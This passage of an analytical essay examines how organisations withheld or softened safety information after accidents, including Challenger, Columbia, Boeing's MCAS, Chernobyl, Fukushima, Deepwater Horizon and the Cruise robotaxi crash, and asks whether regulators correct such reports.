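The senior vice president testified that in that half hour the group had discussed older experiments in which damaged O-rings still sealed, a point that had not come across clearly before. This was an argument for the reversal, but it relied on data the company already had rather than a new test. When the teleconference resumed, Marshall's shuttle project manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

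Reinartz and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone almost immediately afterwards, at 11.30 pm. They told him about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea and the risk of losing parachutes, but not that Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had opposed the launch earlier that evening. Mulloy testified that his level of management was responsible for the matter and had resolved it, and that the cold broke no written launch rule. Aldrich told the Commission that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and the NASA headquarters official in charge of space flight. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

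The officials had also missed earlier warnings. After damage to a backup seal in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row, without Aldrich or the headquarters official knowing. Aldrich later searched NASA's preflight reviews and found one that gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. A review in early 1985 referred to those figures, but later reviews mentioned only that erosion had happened again and was not of concern. The booster project did not classify erosion as an "anomaly", so it never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's office. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the lower end of the right-hand booster, whose joint later failed. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

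One reading of this record is that managers overrode their engineers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. He and Lund both said that the usual burden of proof had switched that evening, so Thiokol had to prove the seals would fail. Its engineers could not prove this, because most cold seals on the earlier flight had held.

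In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan says she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She found instead that waivers were a routine formal step, that the engineers themselves had accepted erosion on earlier flights, and that Marshall's managers reported what the rules told them to report. In her account, nobody conspired, and the disaster resulted from conformity. The Commission's evidence supports part of this account. The Commission found that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers seemed to believe the erosion was critical. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' data because it "didn't hold together".

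The case for delay was stronger than the engineers made it look that night. Their data looked weak. Boisjoly admitted that he could not put a number on his concern, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. But the discussion compared flights with damage and largely ignored those without it. Elsewhere in its report, the Commission noted that all four of the coldest launches had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, damage would fall on all four coldest flights by chance less than once in 200 times. Even a perfect copy of the engineers' charts would not have shown Aldrich how strong the case was.

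Vaughan's reading explains the silence in the flight reviews better than it explains why Reinartz and Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings when they phoned Aldrich. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, testified that he had advised Reinartz that same evening to alert Aldrich. Reinartz agreed that he had made the decision not to. Aldrich said the programme's requirements were for critical problems to be reported to him and then to headquarters. If Lovingood remembered correctly, the rules allowed a call about the O-rings, and he had suggested one several hours before Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about parachutes.

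### The last line of a slide

Spaceflight Now reported that Columbia's crew died because a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. NASA saw the strike on film the next day, and a team of engineers had to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. They asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the team then had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have proved it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden of proof before Challenger.

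For their briefing, the engineers used a computer model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. In tests with foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred. This made it seem cautious, and the slide about it was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers estimated that the piece that struck Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. (Later analysis reduced this to about 400 times.) Crater could badly underestimate the damage from a piece that large, even though it had overestimated the damage from small ones.

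The engineers disclosed this in the slide's last two lines, which state that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" and give both volumes. But those lines were at a low level in a hierarchy of six, under a title that suggested the opposite. The Board drew on an analysis by Tufte, who suggested a different title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a barely detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board. In the sentence about possible serious damage, the engineers wrote only that "it is possible", without specifying what "it" was.

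The engineers then cut the briefing to 40 minutes to fit the schedule, and at the meeting of the managers in charge of the mission it became a three-minute item. Recordings of these meetings show the chair hurrying to conclude that there was no threat to the flight. Engineers at two NASA centres had exchanged worried emails about the strike, but none of the emails reached those managers. According to a Board finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the information available during the mission was enough to determine what the foam had done.

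Tufte blamed the slide format, with its low resolution, dominant titles and nested bullet points, and recommended written technical reports instead. His critics blamed the people who wrote the slides. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) describes how a consultancy, Communication Partners, remade the slide in PowerPoint to state clearly that the tests were insufficient to establish the shuttle's safety. In *Big Brother speaks*, Tufte answered that the same NASA engineers had used both slides and reports, and that two review boards had examined the results and preferred reports.

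That comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the boards did not give readers the same analysis in both formats to see who noticed the danger. The consultants' slide is also weak evidence, because they wrote it after the accident, when everyone knew which line mattered. A report titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism" could also have buried the volumes on page nine. Both sides agree that the title should have stated the limit of the tests.

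The foam had a history like the O-rings'. A piece had struck one of the boosters on a flight in October 2002. The review before the next flight repeated earlier assurances about foam, and the review before Columbia's last flight did not mention the strike. NASA's problem database included foam strikes on the tiles only if somebody had declared them in-flight anomalies, so anyone searching it would have missed some. During Columbia's flight, the chair of the mission's managers reread the argument for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an email.

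The claims heard outside NASA were even more confident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its report, quotes a senior official who testified in September 2001 that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". Flights alone could not have demonstrated this. Even after the 87 missions between the two accidents, all without a loss, the upper 95% limit on the risk of loss was about 3.4% per flight, which is worse than 1 in 100. The claim therefore had to rest on NASA's own analysis, which Tufte thought omitted most of the danger. In comments on a later NASA risk model, Tufte attributed about 65% of the shuttle's observed losses to poor engineering judgement on the ground, which the model did not include as a cause.

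### What the FAA's training group knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal surface at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in an extreme high-speed turn. It needed signals of both a steep angle to the airflow and a high load on the aircraft, and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly, as happened in both crashes.

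Different parts of the FAA heard different descriptions of MCAS. In March 2019, the Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing had sent the agency still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final configuration before certifying the aircraft. The Justice Department later found that Boeing employees had told the FAA officials responsible for airworthiness that MCAS now covered more situations. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separate FAA office that decided how much training pilots needed, knew only about the original version.

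If this group let pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX after a short computer course, airlines would save the cost of simulator training. Investigators for a U.S. House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. They also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and more training.

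On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to agree to removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. He explained that it operated only far outside normal flight, which was a fair description of the version the group had heard about. The group agreed, and in August it provisionally accepted the computer course. On 15 November, Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. In January 2017, Forkner reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report. The group left MCAS out of the final report it published in July, and American airlines' manuals and courses did not describe the system.

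These records up to 15 November are consistent with an honest mistake. One part of Boeing had changed the software without telling the people who described it to the FAA, and on that evidence Forkner was not withholding information when he made his request in March. The messages show that by January he knew MCAS could act at low speed, and the group still relying on the old description did not know this.

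In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing accepted the department's statement of facts and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in a deal that deferred prosecution. The department blamed two technical pilots and said the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. Prosecutors later tried one of the pilots, Forkner, on charges of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

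Boeing never stood trial. In 2024, the department declared that the company had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The two sides reached a new agreement in 2025, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and the department would drop the charge. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest, but that he lacked the authority to refuse it.

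The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions and experts from NASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in fragments spread over many documents and separate groups. Nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for further analysis.

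The House committee judged Boeing more harshly. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), it blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a "lack of transparency" by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Only the majority party's staff wrote the report. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation" among the main factors. "Conflicted representation" refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to do some of its checking. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response in about four seconds. The committee found that several of these authorised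 employees knew of the test, but found no record that any of them had told the FAA. After the first crash, Boeing reported "no process violation or non-compliance" in a presentation to the FAA, according to IEEE ProComm.

### Loss, rules and withholding

The Columbia slide is the clearest case of information being lost in a summary. The difference in volume appeared at the end of the slide, but managers with a full agenda cut the briefing to three minutes. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone removed the figure to hide it from them. The managers' refusal to ask for pictures is a separate problem, because a complete summary would not have included images that nobody had taken.

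Normal reporting rules explain most of why earlier problems at NASA went unreported. The booster project did not have to log erosion as an anomaly, the database did not have to include every foam strike, and the inspectors had no temperature limit that would have made them report a reading of 8°F. The same cause explains much of what went wrong with MCAS before November 2016. Boeing's engineers told the FAA's airworthiness officials about its wider role, but nobody made sure that the training group was told too.

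The best evidence of withholding concerns the training group after 15 November 2016, because Boeing admitted the deception and the messages are dated. Prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that one man defrauded the airlines, but his acquittal does not change what Boeing admitted. The 2012 simulator test may also be a case of withholding, but the committee established only that the authorised employees knew the result, not that they had decided to keep it from the FAA.

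The call to Aldrich falls between following the reporting rules and withholding information. Reinartz and Mulloy knew of Thiokol's first recommendation but left it out, apparently because they believed their own level of management had settled the matter. Mulloy understood the rules as not requiring them to tell Aldrich, but Aldrich thought they did.

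## How do first accounts of an accident change later?

After an accident, the organisation in charge usually has to describe what happened before anyone has examined the wreckage. Its first account may be wrong because nobody knows better yet, or because somebody left out what they knew. Investigators can use the dated test from the valve example to tell which, if they recover what people had written internally by the day of each public statement. They have recovered these records, more or less completely, for the Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear accidents, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and a robotaxi crash in San Francisco.

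### Chernobyl: what the Soviet experts left out in Vienna

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 while staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. On 9 May, the Soviet government offered to share what it knew with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 21 May, the agency's board of governors decided to convene a meeting of experts, which took place in Vienna on 25–29 August.

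In the Soviet report for the IAEA's post-accident review meeting, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) said the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff, and listed six. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, then worked with the Soviet experts on an agreed account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. INSAG's members found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct others, though they warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen also emphasized human error while reassuring the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

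Six years later, INSAG gave far more weight to two features of the reactor's design in its second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, IAEA, 1992).

The first concerns steam. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite keeps the nuclear reaction going, while the cooling water absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The designers calculated that if the core lost all its water, the reaction would first grow and then die out by itself. Later calculations, the earliest from 1980, showed that it would keep growing, to about five times the level at which a reactor's power rises too fast to control.

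The other feature was the design of the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, a section of graphite. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core increased. The emergency button inserted all the rods together, which took 18 seconds. With so few rods in the core that night, pressing it could make the reaction grow for the first several seconds. INSAG thought this was probably a decisive factor, although it could not say for certain what started the surge.

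The 1991 report of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which INSAG reprinted, shows that several Soviet organisations knew about these problems before 1986. In November 1975, a reactor of the same type at Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, but the experts who reviewed the accident asked for a faster emergency shutdown system, which suggests that they blamed the design. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had happened. In late 1983, physicists measured the effect of the rods while starting up Chernobyl's reactor 4 and a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and proposed a limit on how many rods the staff could raise completely, but nobody imposed the limit. Apparently, most of those involved believed that the conditions in which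 the effect mattered would never occur.

The record from before the accident seems to show the kind of information loss and drifting standards that Vaughan described at NASA. The commission thought the designers knew about the flaws but had not calculated the flaws' possible effects. The designers had no calculations for power levels below 50%, and adequate three-dimensional computer models became available only shortly before the accident.

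The omissions in Vienna are harder to excuse. Abagyan and colleagues took their material from the conclusions of the Soviet government's commission on the accident. According to Shteynberg's commission, reports to that government commission had identified design defects and breaches of safety standards by late May or early June 1986, nearly three months before the meeting. The papers for Vienna left out these findings. This was withholding by the definition used here, whoever decided on it, because foreign experts had come to Vienna to learn what caused the accident. INSAG later wrote that its first account would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed how the rods worked.

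The Soviet experts openly listed the steam effect among the reactor's shortcomings. In their chapter on causes, they wrote that the staff's violations had made the emergency system ineffective, but they did not admit that the system itself could add to the surge. A specialist might have inferred this fault from the chapter on improvements, where they announced that the rods would in future always stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, so that moving them down could no longer increase the reaction in its lower part.

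When Western groups tried to reproduce the published power surge from the Soviet data, some found that the steam effect was too weak to explain it, so they looked for another cause and proposed the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the control rods' effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

INSAG-7 also went back over the charges against the staff.

| Soviet charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
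|---|---|
| The staff left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but the operators had no convenient display of the figure |
| An operator's error let the power fall far below the planned level | The cause is uncertain, and no rule forbade running at low power |
| They ran all eight main pumps, some at excessive flow | No rule forbade using eight pumps, but the excessive flow did break one |
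| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown would probably not have saved the reactor |
| They blocked the shutdown signals for water level and steam pressure | Protection against low water still worked at a second setting; not adjusting it was a technical violation |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it; it did not affect the accident, though they left it off for too long |

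The first charge depended on a limit that the 1986 report gave inconsistently. In one passage, Abagyan and colleagues wrote that the rules forbade running with the equivalent of fewer than 30 rods in the core. In another, they wrote that six to eight rods was at most half the permitted minimum, which fits a limit of about 15. According to Shteynberg's commission, the minimum was 15 at the time and rose to 30 only after the accident. The staff broke the rule under either limit, but the higher figure made the breach look twice as large.

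INSAG still faulted the operators, who ran the test at 200 megawatts after failing to reach the planned 700 and changed the procedure on the spot instead of stopping. It also insisted that INSAG-7 retracted INSAG-1 only where the new report said so. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, whom a Soviet court had sentenced to ten years in prison, thought the revision still contained errors. He wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* that he had told the IAEA as early as 1987 that one of its assumptions about the cooling water was false. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he had also been in charge of the test and knew the plant well. The industry's own summary, the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, now puts the flawed design first and the inadequately trained staff second.

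### Fukushima: "core damage" for two months

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors overheated. On 12 March, Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident level 4 on the international scale, which runs from 1 to 7. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the same level as Chernobyl, on 12 April.

Part of this increase happened because the accident was getting worse. On 12 March, only one reactor building had exploded, and most of the release was still to come. The jump to 7 is harder to explain this way. Level 7 starts at a release equivalent to several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a measure of radioactivity). In April the regulator estimated 370,000, most of which had escaped in March. France's nuclear regulator, working from a distance, had already put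 the accident at level 6 on 15 March. The Japanese officials said they needed time to estimate the release, which is plausible with so many instruments out of action, but they could have published a provisional range in the meantime.

It is clearer how the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), changed its wording. The South China Morning Post reported that the company described the reactors as having "core damage" for two months, although it knew the damage was far worse than that phrase meant. It first acknowledged a meltdown in May. A company manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff who followed the manual could have established within three days that a meltdown had occurred.

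TEPCO did publish some of the underlying figures. In the first week, it told reporters that about 70% of the fuel rods in reactor 1 were probably damaged, which was fourteen times the manual's threshold. Readers who knew the threshold could have drawn the right conclusion, but hardly anyone outside the company knew it. Most people had to rely on the milder name, as the agency's official did when the valve's "jam" became a "transient".

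In 2016, three lawyers commissioned by TEPCO found out how the company came to avoid the word "meltdown" after the Fukushima accident. At a press conference on 14 March 2011, a public relations official handed TEPCO's vice president, Sakae Muto, a memo in which the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, told him not to use the word. According to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*, the memo attributed the instruction to the prime minister's office. Shimizu had visited the office the day before.

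A memo showed that Shimizu had banned the word, but the lawyers had less success finding out why or whose idea it was. The Japan Times (2016) reported that they considered government pressure highly likely, partly because someone in the government had been unhappy when TEPCO released a photograph of a wrecked reactor building without telling the government first. They found no direct evidence of an order, and after two interviews Shimizu still could not remember the details. Naoto Kan, the prime minister in 2011, denied giving any such instruction. His chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, also denied it and called the timing of the findings, a month before an election, suspicious (South China Morning Post's *Former Japanese official denies pressuring power company*). A later joint inquiry by TEPCO and the prefecture of Niigata concluded that Shimizu had acted on his own.

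Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator who led a committee overseeing TEPCO's safety work, defended the company. He told reporters that its staff had been trying to make the reactors safe and were not concentrating on their choice of words, and that American regulators do not usually say "meltdown" either (The Japan Times). He is right that the term is loose in ordinary use, but TEPCO had a written definition, and its president during the accident was concerned enough about the wording to send a memo about it during a press conference. In its response to the lawyers' findings, TEPCO (2016) apologised for its former leadership's lack of transparency, and Naomi Hirose, its president in 2016, admitted that the company had concealed the meltdowns.

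TEPCO's statements in the first two days were probably honest, since nobody could see inside the reactors. From 14 March, the company withheld its own assessment by avoiding the word its manual prescribed.

### Deepwater Horizon: 1,000 barrels a day, then 62,000

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. Oil then flowed from a BP well on the seabed for 87 days. The official estimate of the flow rate rose repeatedly, while BP's engineers made their own estimates.

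| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, in barrels a day | BP's internal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 1,000 | – |
| 28 April | 5,000 | Potential flow of up to 146,000, according to securities regulators |
| Until late May | Still 5,000 | As high as 96,000, according to BP's guilty plea |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | "Over 15,000", in an engineer's text message the day before |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | – |
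| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | – |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 | – |

Officials knew little about the leak when they gave their first figures. The well was about 1,500 metres below the surface, and a government scientist had estimated 5,000 barrels a day from rough visual evidence of the leak and the slick. The later figures came from a group of government and independent scientists who had better video and, eventually, pressure readings from the well. If each revision had been as likely to go down as up, the chance of five increases in a row would have been 1 in 32. That suggests a bias towards low figures, but the calculation treats the revisions as independent, and the spill may not be typical because it is famous partly for how its figures kept rising.

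BP had estimates from its engineers that the officials did not, and these varied enormously. The highest described what the well could produce with fewer obstructions, and both 96,000 and 146,000 barrels a day were well above anything the government later accepted. BP therefore did not know the true rate either, but it did know that the 5,000 barrels a day it reported to the public and Congress was near the bottom of its engineers' range.

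BP vice president David Rainey gave evidence on 4 May at a closed-door briefing held by Ed Markey, chair of the House subcommittee on energy and the environment (Markey (2012)). Press reports that day said BP had conceded a worst case of 60,000 barrels. Markey then asked in writing for BP's estimates of the actual flow. In its 2012 plea agreement, BP admitted that "through Rainey, it withheld documents and provided false and misleading information" in reply, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *BP to pay $4-billion criminal fine in Deepwater Horizon spill* (2012).

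That admission covered one of 14 criminal counts. The rest concerned the explosion and its effects, including the eleven deaths. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty* records that the company was sentenced in January 2013 to $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties. BP stressed that only one count concerned what it had told Congress, and that the other 13 arose from a negligent misreading of a pressure test, which it had acknowledged two years earlier (24/7 Wall St., *BP Slapped with Massive Fine and Pleads Guilty to 11 Felony Counts*, 2012).

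In a separate case, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, accused BP of repeating the 5,000 figure in three filings between 29 April and 4 May despite internal data that pointed to much higher flows. BP paid $525 million to settle (IVN).

In 2015, a judge dismissed the charge that Rainey had obstructed Congress, and a jury acquitted him of making false statements. BP had admitted a deception, but no court convicted the person it named, as also happened with Boeing and its pilot Mark Forkner. A company may plead guilty for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so its plea is weaker evidence about any one person than about the documents. Nobody disputes that the higher estimates existed and that Congress did not get them.

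The text message in the table shows why the figure mattered beyond public relations. On 26 May, BP began pumping heavy mud into the well to stop the flow, in an attempt known as "top kill". According to prosecutors, its engineers had concluded that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were coming out. That evening, one of them, Kurt Mix, wrote that the flow rate was too high. The attempt failed three days later. Anyone outside BP who believed the official figure of 5,000 barrels a day would have thought it had a good chance of working.

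BP argued in court that the government's final estimate of 4.9 million barrels was much too high. In 2015, a federal judge settled on 4 million, or an average of about 46,000 barrels a day. That daily average was nine times the figure BP had given Congress.

### Cruise: a video meant to speak for itself

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Of the four accidents, its crash is the most like the AI agent incidents of 2026, because software was in control and the developer held nearly all the records. At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

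General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, shows what the company knew almost hour by hour.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, so Cruise's executives began correcting them. At 12.16 am, the press team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was false, but the lawyers found that its writers did not know that. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two or three car lengths behind the car. His photographs were in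 a company database by 2.23 am, but the lawyers could not establish who had looked at them.

At 3.45 am, an engineer who had examined the car's data told a chat channel with 77 members that the car had moved on with the pedestrian underneath. More than a hundred people joined a 6 am meeting where staff discussed this, and by 6.28 am they had access to the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging. At 6.45 am, the senior leaders considered correcting their public statement but decided against it because, one participant recalled, they thought they would lose credibility by editing it. Afterwards, an employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

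The press team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Cruise didn't delete it from the prepared answers until 13 October. The line was an honest mistake at 12.16 am, but by breakfast the company knew it was wrong. Aaron McLear, the head of communications, defended withholding the details by saying the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may excuse silence, but it doesn't excuse knowingly giving reporters a false statement.

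Cruise treated its regulators differently. Before a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, six employees discussed which video to show and chose the full one so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". According to notes of the discussion, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the group prepared an answer in case the agency asked about it.

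The call began at 10.30 am. An engineer played the video two or three times over his home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. He once stopped it after the first impact to take questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The agency received a copy of the full video within hours. Meetings with the mayor's office and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went much the same way. Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss even when it played without interruption (Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024)).

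The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They also thought that the leaders' preoccupation with proving the Nissan was to blame had shaped what Cruise told the government. Fortune (2024) quoted them calling Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent". But OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported they did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled its regulators.

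The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Cruise employees said they showed the full video to the city's police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them the same day, which would have been strange if Cruise had wanted to hide it from the authorities. One of the two people who briefed the mayor's office told the lawyers that she had not known about the dragging. But the lawyers were working for Cruise and General Motors, and they interviewed no regulators. The DMV maintained that Cruise had played it only part of the video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic examination of Cruise's computers could not determine which video the company had shown.

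The definition of withholding used here depends less on intent. Some of those briefing NHTSA knew about the dragging, expected the agency to care, and could see that the video was not playing properly, but they did not mention the dragging. Intending to let the video show it might excuse their silence in the first minutes of the call, but not after the picture froze.

Cruise's written reports are an even clearer case, because no video accompanied them. Federal rules required the company to report the crash within a day and again ten days later. Neither report mentioned the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and California's utilities commission $112,500.

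The fines were small compared with the other consequences. On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Most of this resulted from how the company behaved after the crash. A human driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise could have told the DMV about both the Nissan and the dragging on the same call.

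### The case for saying little at first

People who have to speak in the first hours of an accident can reasonably defend being cautious, because their instruments may be broken and a wrong alarm can hurt people. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, officials at the American nuclear regulator feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The reactor contained too little oxygen for that, but the fear reached the press. Roughly 140,000 people left the area that week, for this and other reasons. Evacuation can also kill people. Dozens of patients from a hospital and a nursing home near Fukushima died during their evacuation or soon after it.

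The early stories about Cruise were a milder false alarm. Journalists and the city's fire department left out the Nissan, so thousands of people read that a robotaxi had run a woman down with no other car involved. Cruise was right to correct this quickly. If an organisation raises an alarm and then withdraws it, fewer people may also listen to its next warning.

The usual reply is that a company can state its uncertainty without claiming more than it knows. In April 2010, BP could have told officials that its engineers' estimates ran from a few thousand barrels a day to over a hundred thousand, and explained what each depended on. TEPCO could have announced that its readings exceeded the level its manual called a meltdown, and that nobody could yet inspect the fuel. Cruise could simply have said, "The car moved again after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath, and we are finding out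 why."

Defenders of caution can fairly object that the public will not hear the uncertainty, because a reporter given a range of 5,000 to 100,000 may print only the larger number. The caveats that Sumner and colleagues tracked in health news often did reach readers, but nobody has shown that the same holds on the first day of a disaster. In any case, this worry about the public is no reason to withhold a range from a regulator or a congressional committee, whose staff can interpret it.

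Stating uncertainty also takes more than a general disclaimer. INSAG rightly warned in 1986 that its report was unlikely to be correct in every detail, but it did not say which details to doubt. Other experts would have known where to look if INSAG had written, "We have not seen an analysis of how the control rods behave when they enter the core." INSAG could have written this only if it had noticed the gap, which the Soviet experts helping to write the report knew about.

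Caution in an early statement can prevent only harm that the statement could cause. On 12 March, two days before Shimizu's memo, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the Fukushima plant to leave. Avoiding the word "meltdown" after that could not spare those people an evacuation. It may have prevented some panic further away, but it also deprived people outside the zone of information they could have used to decide whether to stay.

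Caution also explains less as evidence arrives. It can explain the Cruise press team's account until 3.45 am, or until 6.45 am allowing for the time news takes to reach the people in charge. It can explain TEPCO's account until the company's readings passed the threshold in the manual. It can hardly explain the Soviet experts' account, because they had four months to prepare for Vienna and the most important measurements of the rods were more than two years old.

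## Do regulators correct reassuring reports or repeat them?

A regulator can correct a reassuring report only if it has other information to compare it with, and most of what it knows comes from the company. Regulators of chemical plants, power stations and now AI developers therefore depend on self-reporting, in which companies tell the regulator about their own incidents and risks. If a company doesn't report a problem that causes no visible harm, such as an explosion or dead fish, nobody outside the company may notice the omission.

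### Two incidents at a French chemical plant

Researchers rarely see a company decide against reporting. In *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (2010), Etienne describes a French polymer plant with about 350 employees that belonged to an American group. In two successive incidents, a stirrer in a reaction vessel stopped, first because of a power cut and then because of a software fault, and the reaction ran out of control. A catch tank and a filter contained most of the material, so only a little gas escaped. But the incidents exposed a design flaw that the engineers had apparently missed. If the other safeguards had also failed, the plant could have released a large amount of toxic gas.

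The managers did not tell the inspectorate about either incident, although French law required the plant to do so and Etienne has little doubt that they knew this. They recorded both incidents in an internal register and informed the parent company, which sent a safety expert from the United States. They also asked the head of Etienne's research team to help find a technical solution.

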